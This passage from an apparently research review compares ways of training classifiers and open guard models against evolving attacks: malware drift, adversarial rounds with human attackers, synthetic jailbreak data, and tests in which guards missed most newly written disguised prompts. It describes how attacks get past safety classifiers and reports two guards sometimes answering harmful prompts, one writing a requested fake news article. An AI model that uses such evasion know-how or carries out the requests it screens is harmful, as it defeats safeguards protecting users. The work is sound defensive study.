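| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall from 14% to 9% with 200 labels on the older apps. Part of the improvement came from one malware family that had caused more misses than any other. Only the new method picked out members of that family for labelling, so its detector recovered quickly while the earlier one kept missing them.

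The results on newer apps are less encouraging. The new method's advantage was larger, but the detector still missed more than a fifth of malware with 400 labels a month, and going from 50 labels to 200 didn't help. Active learning clearly beats leaving a detector alone, but the protection a given number of labels provides seems to depend heavily on the period tested.

All these experiments also make active learning look better than it would in practice, because the researchers took labels from the verdicts that antivirus scanners eventually reached, not from analysts. Pendlebury and colleagues note that such verdicts take about a year to settle. An analyst who has to decide within the month will sometimes be wrong, most likely on the unfamiliar programs that active learning selects.

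### Retraining only when the data change

Retraining on a fixed schedule wastes effort in months when little has changed. Mishra and Stamp instead retrained when a statistical measure suggested drift. They took five families of Android malware, sorted each family's samples by date and divided them into batches of 50. They grouped the samples in each pair of neighbouring batches into clusters and measured how compact and well separated the clusters were. If this measure changed by more than 0.05 from one pair to the next, they trained a new model.

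Across the five families, this required 256 models, compared with 423 when training one for every batch. Average accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. The reduction in models ranged from 31% for the family that changed most often to 49% for the one that changed least.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared this trigger with two others on the same families. Their new trigger learns the region that contains most of a batch's samples, then checks whether the share of samples outside it changes in later batches. With a small neural network as the classifier, average accuracy was 82.5% without retraining and 96.7% with retraining on every batch. The new trigger reached 94.9% with about 65% fewer retrainings than retraining on every batch. The clustering trigger was almost as accurate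 with 58% fewer, and a standard statistical test reached 93.8% with 69% fewer.

So a trigger can avoid more than half the retrainings with a loss of about two points, at least in this setting. The task was easy, though, because the classifiers in both studies only had to tell one malware family from another and never saw a harmless app. The researchers had also sorted the samples by family beforehand, which nobody can do with unknown files. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose their models' settings using the test data, which they acknowledge makes the accuracies an upper bound, although it affected all the regimes alike.

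This kind of trigger would be harder to use where attacks are rare. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among a million harmless exchanges, a completely new style of attack would hardly change the overall statistics. An attacker could also introduce changes gradually, so that no two consecutive batches differed enough to activate the trigger.

### When a detector labels its own training data

Self-training would eliminate the work of labelling new samples. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updated itself this way, and its developers reported that it lost only a little accuracy over a long period. Kan and other researchers re-examined it in 2021 and found, according to Chen and colleagues, that self-training quickly caused the classifier to "poison itself". Mishra and Stamp add that DroidEvolver performed much worse than its developers had claimed, and that Kan's group built a modified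 version, DroidEvolver++, to correct the flaws.

Suppose, for example, that a new malware family produces 100 apps in a month and the detector catches 40 of them. Self-training adds those 40 to the training set as malware and the other 60 as harmless. The detector then learns to treat the family's shared features as signs of a harmless app, so the next version might catch only 20 of the next 100. The 80 it misses are also added as harmless, and the version after that does worse still. These mistakes do more damage than random ones, which would partly cancel out, because they all concern the same family and push the detector in the same direction.

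The usual precaution is to keep only the detector's high-confidence labels. This works if most of its mistakes fall near the boundary between harmless and malicious programs, but new malware can fall well inside the region the detector classifies as harmless. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an earlier mapping method, trained on two malware families and harmless apps, placed about half the members of a third family in or near the harmless region. Harmless apps make up about 90% of the data, so an unfamiliar program is more likely to end up near them.

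DroidEvolver's failure doesn't rule out every form of self-training. *ADAPT* (2025) reports that a newer method using a detector's own labels consistently beat competing methods on five collections of Android, Windows and PDF malware. Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, still consider adaptation without any human labels largely unexplored. Piet and colleagues have tried self-training on jailbreaks, but new jailbreaks may resemble old ones more or less closely than new malware resembles old malware.

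### Whether artificial attacks prepare a detector for real ones

These studies retrained detectors on malware that people had written and released. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) came closer to the question about synthetic data in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They tested whether training a classifier on artificial attacks that are easy to generate but could never occur in practice protects it against realistic ones.

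A program can produce unrealistic attacks when it alters the numbers that describe an item without checking that they still make sense. For example, it might generate a record of network traffic that lists ten connections of 100 bytes each but a total of 5,000 bytes, which no attacker could produce. Realistic attacks take longer to generate because the program has to alter a working object without breaking it. For Windows malware, each realistic example took 45 seconds, compared with two thousandths of a second for an unrealistic one.

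The researchers tried this in three domains and got a different result in each. In the first, detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), training on impossible records worked as well as training on realistic ones. On one of the three datasets, the original detector caught none of the realistic attacks, and either kind of training raised this to 100%. Detection also reached 100% on the other two datasets. However, these scores are for a single attack program, and one of the detectors was not much better than chance at recognising ordinary botnet traffic.

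For text, the unrealistic attacks misspelled words and the realistic ones replaced words with synonyms. The table shows how often each classifier correctly classified texts altered by a synonym attack.

| Classifier | No extra training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Tweets, offensive or not | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
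| News stories, by topic | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Misspellings helped in every case, but much less than synonyms did. Generating four times as many misspelled examples did not close the gap. Even the best tweet classifier misclassified most of the altered tweets, although it classified 78% of ordinary tweets correctly.

In the third domain, Windows malware, training on unrealistic attacks gave little or no protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how each attack moves an item within the classifier's internal representation or its list of features. Unrealistic attacks helped when they moved items in roughly the same direction as real attacks and about as far. The malware attacks moved items in different directions and over much shorter distances.

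Direction seems to explain more than distance does. On the botnet dataset where detection rose from zero to 100%, the unrealistic attacks gave full protection even though they moved items only about a quarter as far as the realistic ones. But direction can't explain everything, because training on misspellings gave only partial protection against synonym attacks, though both moved texts in very similar directions. The researchers found that the misspelled examples were bunched together while the synonym examples spread more widely, so training on misspellings left many possible attacks uncovered. That would also explain why adding more misspelled examples didn't help.

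Somebody could send a jailbreak written by a language model, so it is more like the synonym attacks than the impossible traffic records. The text experiments are somewhat encouraging, because training on one synonym program's attacks protected classifiers about as well against a second program, which chose its words differently, as against the first. But both programs only swapped synonyms, and a person trying to get past a classifier can rewrite the whole text.

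## Classifiers trained against people in repeated rounds

Researchers can pay people to attack a classifier instead of generating attacks with a program. They then retrain the classifier on the attacks that got past it and let people try again. This finds attacks that simple active learning misses, because people trying to beat the classifier look for ones it confidently marks as harmless.

### Three rounds with crowdworkers

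In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier for offensive language trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points for beating it, with two tries at each point. After collecting 1,000 messages that got past the classifier, they retrained it and began the next round. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and trained a separate series of classifiers on those.

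Workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. About 18% of the comparison messages contained profanity, but no more than 3% of the attacks did in any round. The attacks relied more on negation, figures of speech and remarks that offend only a reader who knows certain facts.

The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, for the original classifier and the last one in each series.

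| Test messages | Original | Trained on comparison messages | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Comparison messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The original classifier scored zero by design, because every attack had to get past it. The two retrained classifiers learned from equal numbers of offensive messages, so the main difference is whether the writers were trying to beat a classifier. The one trained on ordinary offensive messages did fairly well on the first round of attacks but very poorly on the third. The one trained on attacks did better, but 59.9 is still a weak score for a classifier that had trained on other messages from the same round. It also flagged more harmless text, with 71% precision on Wikipedia comments compared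 with 85% for the original.

The researchers then asked workers to continue a conversation with an offensive reply, and the workers' average score went back up to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier so far. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself, but not as a reply to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. After retraining on replies like this, a classifier that could read the conversation scored 66, and one that read only the reply scored 59. More examples helped, but the classifier also needed to read the conversation, which it hadn't been shown before. Anthropic made a similar change years later when it began judging answers together with prompts.

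### Four rounds with trained annotators

For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries over four rounds. The first classifier was trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets of hateful and toxic language. Annotators tried to fool the classifier with hateful text that looked harmless and harmless text that looked hateful. In the last two rounds, they took inspiration from real hate sites.

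The first row of the next table shows how often entries fooled the classifier in use at the time. The other rows show F1 scores on held-out entries from each round, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that fooled the current classifier | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Original classifier | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
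| Retrained with round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Retrained with rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Retrained with rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

A classifier's scores on rounds after those it was trained on are the most informative. Training on round 1 doubled the score on that round but did not improve the scores on rounds 3 and 4. Adding round 2 to the training data raised both scores by 14 points, and adding round 3 raised the round 4 score by only one point.

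Round 2 was probably so useful because its entries were more varied. Annotators worked from a list of 22 kinds of text known to confuse classifiers. Half their entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, such as changing the target of an insult from a minority to the local council. But annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's output, so some of the fall in the error rate after round 1 may be due to the change in task.

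The error rate barely moved between the last two rounds. Vidgen and colleagues point out that annotators were becoming more skilled, so the classifier could have been improving even though the rate stayed flat. That is plausible, but the one-point gain on round 4 suggests that the classifier was no longer improving much. On HateCheck, a fixed set of 3,728 test sentences, accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the last one, even though annotators were still fooling the last one with more than a quarter of their entries. HateCheck covers many of the same weaknesses as the list from round 2, so it was not a fully independent test.

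The results also support keeping old attacks in the training set, the precaution suggested by the cycles in the spam-filter game. A classifier trained only on round 2 scored 74.9 on held-out entries from round 4, while one trained on about as many entries from round 4 alone scored 69.6.

### Minutes to failure

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the research group Redwood Research tried to build a classifier that would almost never fail. They had a language model continue short stories by one sentence, and trained the classifier to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. They set it to be very cautious, so it also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This did little damage to the stories because the model could write another continuation.

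They then trained the classifier on three successive kinds of attack. Contractors wrote the first 1,492 examples unaided. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce another 12,514. For the last 4,904, contractors used a search tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Ordinary error rates could not show whether this had worked. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 continuations. The false negative rate on new attacks was also uninformative, because the researchers counted only attacks that got past the classifier, which makes the rate 100% by definition. So they measured how long contractors took to find each failure. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

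| | Original classifier | After all three kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Without the search tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the search tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Time to failure is a useful measure because it estimates the attacker's effort in the formal game between classifier and attacker. It can also distinguish between two classifiers that both look perfect on ordinary text, and it allows the effects of the defender's training and the attacker's tool to be compared in minutes. Training roughly doubled the time, but an attacker who acquired the tool after the training would need 26 minutes, not much more than the 20 minutes an attacker without the tool needed before the training.

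Doubling the time also protects less than it seems to. If failures turn up at random at a steady rate, and m is the average number of minutes per failure, the chance of finding at least one in an hour is

1 − e^(−60/m).

Without the tool, that chance fell from 95% to 74%. Over a full working day, the chance is close to 100% with either classifier. Like the burdens that mail companies placed on senders, the extra minutes would hinder a spammer far more than someone who needs to succeed only once.

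Another limitation is that time spent finding a failure counts the same whether the failure is trivial or severe. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, with injuries that the text only implied. One of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to get a text with an unmistakable death past the classifier.

Encouragingly, attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so training had fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones. But four months later the team was less satisfied. Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of text made with the team's own tools. If so, the final classifier would have been little harder to beat than the original for an attacker using different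 methods.

### Hired attackers and real ones

Any classifier trained against a small group may be learning that group's writing habits. In Vidgen and colleagues' second round, scores were high when every annotator's entries appeared in both the training and test data, but dropped substantially when some annotators' entries were kept out of training. From then on, about half of each test set came from people whose entries were not in the training data. Annotators had also been reusing sentence templates that fooled the classifier, changing only the name of the targeted group, until the researchers banned the practice.

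Redwood's contractors also repeated simple tactics. The team retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and dmz recommends retraining after each small batch instead, so that a tactic stops working soon after someone finds it. Frequent retraining is sensible, but the training data would still lack tactics that nobody in the group would think of.

Hired attackers also need only an example that counts, so they can choose the easiest, whereas a real attacker usually wants a particular piece of content and may keep trying for weeks. But the hired attackers in these studies could see the classifier's verdict or score immediately and try again without risking a ban, which outsiders often can't do. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, and it probably depends on how much the real attacker stands to gain. Anthropic later hired experts to attack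 its safeguards, but mainly to test a classifier trained on synthetic data.

The more practical objection is that this training is expensive. Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour for work spread over four months, and also needed specialists to train them and settle disputed labels. The cost per example also rises as the classifier improves. At the rates Ziegler and colleagues measured with the tool, finding 1,000 failures would take about 220 hours with the original classifier and about 430 with the final one.

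### Testing machine-written data on human text

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 instead of people to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half were hateful and half harmless, and almost all were free of slurs and swearing. For 14,174 of them, they steered GPT-3's choice of words towards text that an existing classifier would misjudge. They then trained two classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on an equal mix of steered and ordinary statements.

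The table shows each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random hateful item higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test text | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit hate on Twitter | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Entries from the four annotator rounds | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
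| Machine-written statements | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Synthetic training improved every score on human-written text, so some of what the classifiers learned carried over. But the scores on machine-written text were far higher, and a developer who looked only at those would have badly overestimated the classifiers. The human writers also weren't adapting to these classifiers. The annotators in the third row had adapted to earlier ones, and they had finished before GPT-3 wrote any of the training data. The results therefore show that synthetic data can help with unfamiliar human text, but not whether it still helps once writers respond to the classifiers.

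Steering GPT-3 towards a classifier's mistakes did not make clearly better training data. Classifiers trained only on steered statements did about as well on human text as those trained only on ordinary ones. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. Steering GPT-3 away from text that the classifier would catch often removed the hate too, but the researchers labelled each statement according to the prompt that produced it. When people checked statements from 62 hateful prompts, they agreed with the label for 68% of the ordinary statements and only 40% of the steered ones.

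Ziegler and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to train a language model to attack their story classifier. They could not automatically check whether a story contained an injury, and the model often produced false alarms instead of missed injuries. Labels for disguised requests are also less reliable in data used to train guard models. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rechecked prompts in one such dataset, WildGuardMix. They judged 18.7% of the adversarial prompts marked "safe" to be harmful, compared with 7.0% of the non-adversarial ones.

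Newer synthetic data looks better, at least on fixed tests. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used eight language models to write in the voices of 2,285 characters, more than half of them based on people who had written real hateful posts. Generating 791,283 statements cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours of computing on graphics chips, not counting the models that labelled them. A small classifier trained on a selection of these statements averaged an F1 score of 77.5 on four benchmarks. The classifier from the four annotator rounds averaged 75.2 on the same benchmarks, and 78.1 after further training on the synthetic data.

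A classifier trained on cheap machine-written text can do as well on benchmarks like these as one trained on months of human attacks. But the two classifiers also differ in design, one of the benchmarks is itself machine-written, and nobody in these tests was trying to beat either classifier.

The characters were meant to add variety, which synthetic text often lacks. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite rude text politely. Models trained on machine-written rudeness did up to 30% worse than those trained on human examples, because the machine-written text repeated the same few insults.

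### When the attacker is also a machine

A language model can also replace the people in these rounds. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one model to attack another for 12 rounds, retraining the target after each. Across three runs, the attacker's success rate against a frozen copy of the target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Its attacks also became more alike, as the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same topic fell to about 62% of its starting value. The target was a chatbot, but a classifier trained this way would have the same problem of learning from an increasingly narrow set of attacks.

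The attacker was rewarded only for success, not for varying its methods, so other training setups may avoid some of the narrowing. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful trained attackers tended to produce more varied attacks, though even the best attackers' output was slightly less varied than an untrained model's. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated methods succeeded more often than people on most of the challenges it compared, but people sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning.

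This suggests using people to find new kinds of attack and machines to generate many variations of them. Ziegler and colleagues did this on a small scale, using GPT-3 to turn contractors' attacks into more than eight times as many paraphrases. Contractors took longer to beat the classifier trained with the paraphrases than the one trained on the human attacks alone.

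## Open guard models: benchmark scores and unfamiliar attacks

Developers of open guard models, which anyone can download and run beside a chatbot, already divide the work roughly this way. People supply the list of harms and some of the jailbreak tactics, and language models write most of the examples. The best of these guards score around 90 out of 100 on public benchmarks, but in a November 2025 test, the guard with the highest overall score caught only about a third of a set of newly written attacks.

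### How developers build a training set

Developers start with a list of harms, as in Anthropic's constitution method. For the guard model WildGuard, Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) listed 13 kinds of harm under four headings (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses) and had a language model write requests for each. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) says Alibaba's developers also gave the model that wrote their requests keywords to include, so that requests about explosives would not all use the same word.

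A guard trained only on these requests might learn to block any mention of a dangerous subject, so developers add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Alibaba paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" to keep the guard from treating "make" as a warning sign. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM's developers generated ten types of harmless lookalike, including figures of speech and words with two meanings. Developers still use this method. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents whose training data pairs each risky example with a harmless one that shares its surface features.

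The next step is to disguise some of the requests. Rao and colleagues searched public logs of real chatbot conversations for suspicious prompts and had GPT-4 separate each jailbreak tactic from the request it concealed. They then applied two to seven randomly chosen tactics to each new request. They disguised about as many harmless requests as harmful ones, so that a classifier could not infer the label from the disguise alone. A machine wrote these examples using tactics that came from people. IBM's developers used 24 rewriting strategies, mostly from earlier research, along with programs that search automatically for successful attacks.

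A guard model that will also classify answers needs harmful answers in its training set, and chatbots with safety training rarely write them. Alibaba got them from a model that had not yet had safety training. Rao and colleagues sent each prompt to several models with an added instruction either to comply or to refuse.

Finally, language models also supply most of the labels. Alibaba combined the votes of several of its own models, which gave an F1 score above 0.9 on a set that people had labelled. It then split the data in half and used models trained on each half to correct the labels in the other. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 check the labels. On a sample of 500 items, its labels matched the majority view of human annotators 92% of the time for harmful prompts, but only 82% for harmful answers. *Paved with True Intents* later found that wrong labels in this dataset were more common among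 the disguised prompts.

Keeping only the synthetic examples that models label the same way can also make a dataset too easy, because it tends to remove the ambiguous cases that a clever attacker would look for. *Libra* (2025) describes a Chinese-language guard whose developers filtered synthetic examples this way, using two models. To compensate, they trained the guard further on harder real-world data.

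### A small amount of real data

WildGuard's training set has an exact breakdown:

| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written by language models | 75,380 | 87% |
| Written by annotators for earlier safety datasets | 9,491 | 11% |
| Sent to chatbots by real users | 1,888 | 2% |

Alibaba says its 1.19 million training examples include both human-annotated and synthetic data, but it gives no comparable split. IBM had people label 7,000 prompt-answer pairs, then another 1,000 that an early version of the guard classified with low confidence (active learning), and about 2,000 synthetic pairs. IBM doesn't say how much synthetic data it used in total.

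Rao and colleagues also retrained WildGuard, leaving out one data source at a time. Removing the real users' prompts, only 2% of the data, lowered its F1 score by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a benchmark of prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. On WildGuard's own test set, which came from the same synthetic process as most of the training data, the score fell only from 88.9 to 88.7. A developer who looked only at that test would have seen almost no benefit from the real prompts.

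This comparison is some of the best evidence that synthetic data leaves gaps, because it changes the data but not the model. The result is also encouraging, since 1,888 prompts are cheap to collect. But the people who wrote them were not responding to WildGuard, so the result applies more to ordinary users than to adaptive adversaries.

When WildGuard screened the prompts and answers of a chatbot with little protection of its own, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the chatbot refused only 0.4% of harmless requests. This is WildGuard's most impressive result, but the same caution applies, because the 2,000 test attacks came from the project that had supplied the method for disguising the training prompts.

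### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Public datasets supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and Young wrote the other 145 for the study. More than half of the new prompts were disguised as research or business enquiries. The guards were supposed to block 135 of the new prompts and allow the other ten.

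Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5 points, which Young took as a sign that it generalised best. But these figures exaggerate the drop for some guards, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless conversation. A guard that blocks almost nothing gets those 500 right but scores badly on the new set, where nearly every prompt is supposed to be harmful. Its accuracy would fall even if the new attacks were no harder to detect than the old ones.

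The last two columns of the table show results for the harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's totals. The ranges cover every possible outcome on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
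| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

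The tenth guard, a community version of LlamaGuard, caught 4.5% of all the harmful prompts.

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about equally few of the old and new attacks, so its apparent 26-point loss doesn't mean it got worse at catching them. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also did about equally well on both sets, but only because it missed half the harmful prompts in each. The three strongest guards did get worse on the new set, and Qwen3Guard's drop is still more than 50 points when only harmful prompts are counted.

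Young puts the margin of error on the new prompts at 8.2 points either way, so Qwen3Guard's true score on prompts like these could be anywhere from about 26% to 42%, still far below 91%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's loss of 6.5 points could easily be due to chance. The margin covers only chance variation among similar prompts. A different author would have had different ideas about what might fool a guard, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to work.

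Two guards also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. One of them wrote the fake news article that the prompt had asked for. A system that treats an unreadable verdict as "safe" would let such a request through.

### Why the scores fell

Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public test prompts, a problem known as contamination. This is plausible because the prompts were available online, but Young concedes that the study can't prove it. WildGuard's training set is public, so anyone can check it for copies of those prompts. Even if there are none, WildGuard's developers took their tactics from real conversations, which probably included jailbreaks similar to the 2022 and 2023 ones in Young's public set. Learning those tactics is legitimate and useful because many people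 reuse old jailbreaks, but it doesn't help much against someone who invents a new one.

A guard can fail a test because the test falls outside its job, so claims of contamination need care. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a small detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data but scored zero on JailbreakBench, and attributes the difference to memorisation. But JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, and this detector looks for prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in text to hijack an AI system. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught no plain harmful requests. A prompt-injection detector would therefore be expected to score zero on JailbreakBench whether or not it had memorised anything.

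Guards can also do well on familiar data by recognising its style. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read prompts from 18 datasets. For one model, the AUC was 0.996 when training and testing both included examples from every dataset, but 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

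The reason seems to be that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising any of these eleven was enough to label its prompts correctly. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

This problem also occurs with human-written data. One of the datasets was a collection of real, harmless emails from the energy company Enron, and accuracy on it fell from 99% to 83% when the classifier had not trained on it. Any single collection has its own patterns, whoever wrote it. The loss on unfamiliar datasets also varied, at 25 points for one and one point for another, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from benchmark scores.

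Some of the "misses" in Young's study may be disagreements about what a guard should block. The new prompts include a customer's plea for a late refund because their grandmother had died, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The study classed the chemicals question as one of ten "boundary cases" and counted a guard as wrong when it let one through. People could reasonably disagree with that, and a refund request doesn't obviously belong to any of Qwen3Guard's categories of harm. Young reports almost perfect agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts, but this doesn't show that their labels match Alibaba's policy.

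Qwen3Guard's scores show how much disagreements over what counts as unsafe can matter. The model can label a prompt "controversial", and the user chooses whether to count that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the Aegis benchmark, the 8B version has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat the order reverses, with 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Changing the mode moved each score by 14 to 15 points, without anyone attacking the model.

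The choice of mode also inflates the guard's average. Alibaba reports an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode did better on each. A company running the guard has to pick a mode before it knows what users will send, and in either mode alone the average is about 86, roughly the same as WildGuard's.

The new prompts may also have been harder. Rao and colleagues' test set contains both direct and disguised prompts, labelled under a single policy, so it gives some idea of how much disguise matters. LlamaGuard 2 had an F1 score of 85.6 on the direct prompts and 46.1 on the disguised ones. WildGuard, which was trained on disguises made by the same method, scored 91.7 and 85.5. Disguise alone can therefore lower a guard's F1 score by about 40 points, and synthetic training can prevent most of that loss when the disguises resemble those in the training data.

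Machine-written prompts can also be harder for guard models than human-written ones. *NodeSyn* (2026) compared sets of queries about self-harm and found that one guard model classified 13.69% of the human-written queries as safe, but 56.35% of a set of complex synthetic ones. Some of the synthetic queries may have been ambiguous enough that classifying them as safe was reasonable. Still, the result counts against the idea that guards fail because human-written prompts are harder than machine-written ones.

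Policy and difficulty probably explain a good part of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop, and familiarity with old jailbreaks probably explains much of the rest, but Young's data aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. Separating them would require a group of people to write plain and disguised versions of the same requests, labelled under the guard's own policy. Failures on the plain versions would point to unfamiliar style or subject matter, and any additional failures on the disguised versions would measure the effect of the disguise.

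### Whether the share of synthetic data matters

If synthetic data caused the drop, guards trained on more of it should show a larger drop. Of the guards in Young's study whose training data is described here, only WildGuard has a known share of synthetic data, and one guard isn't enough to establish a trend. The published account of Granite Guardian also covers version 3.0, while Young tested versions 3.2 and 3.3.

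Comparisons within a model family don't support the theory. LlamaGuard-3-1B lost 9.9 points and LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26.2. The two Granite guards lost 6.5 and 37.9. Guards from one developer probably share much of their training data, so something else must explain much of the difference. Each guard's score on the public attacks is likely one factor, because a guard that catches few of them can't lose many points. WildGuard, with 87% synthetic data, had the second-largest loss but still caught more of the new attacks than several guards with smaller losses.

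### Human and synthetic text compared directly

Researchers studying ordinary text classifiers can change only the source of the training data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this for ten tasks in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, using equal amounts of real and synthetic data. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic examples, either from instructions alone or after seeing a few real examples each time. The table gives F1 scores on real text, averaged over the classes, for a small language model trained on each kind of data.

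| Task | Real data | Synthetic, instructions only | Synthetic, with real examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Classifiers trained on synthetic data were nearly good enough at detecting spam but did little better than guessing at detecting sarcasm. Li and colleagues had crowdworkers compare how subjective the tasks were and found that these classifiers generally did worse on the more subjective ones. Within most tasks, the classifiers also did better on items whose labels people agreed on.

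Showing the generator a few real examples usually helped, and for humour recovered three-quarters of the loss. On irony, the synthetic data worked better than the real data, perhaps because language models are good at that sort of creative writing. The benefit of real examples fits WildGuard's results with its 1,888 real prompts, although those prompts went directly into the training set.

A blunt request for a dangerous recipe is probably more like spam, because its wording reveals the intent. A disguised request is more like sarcasm, because the guard has to infer what the writer wants from words that suggest something else. If the comparison holds, synthetic training should work well against crude attacks and poorly against subtle ones, but these experiments didn't test that directly.

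Li and colleagues suspected that lack of variety was part of the problem. The real examples differed more from one another than the synthetic ones did, and the difference tended to be larger on the subjective tasks. Pletenev and colleagues found an extreme case, in which the human data contained 390 different insults while one language model used a single swear word more than 15,000 times.

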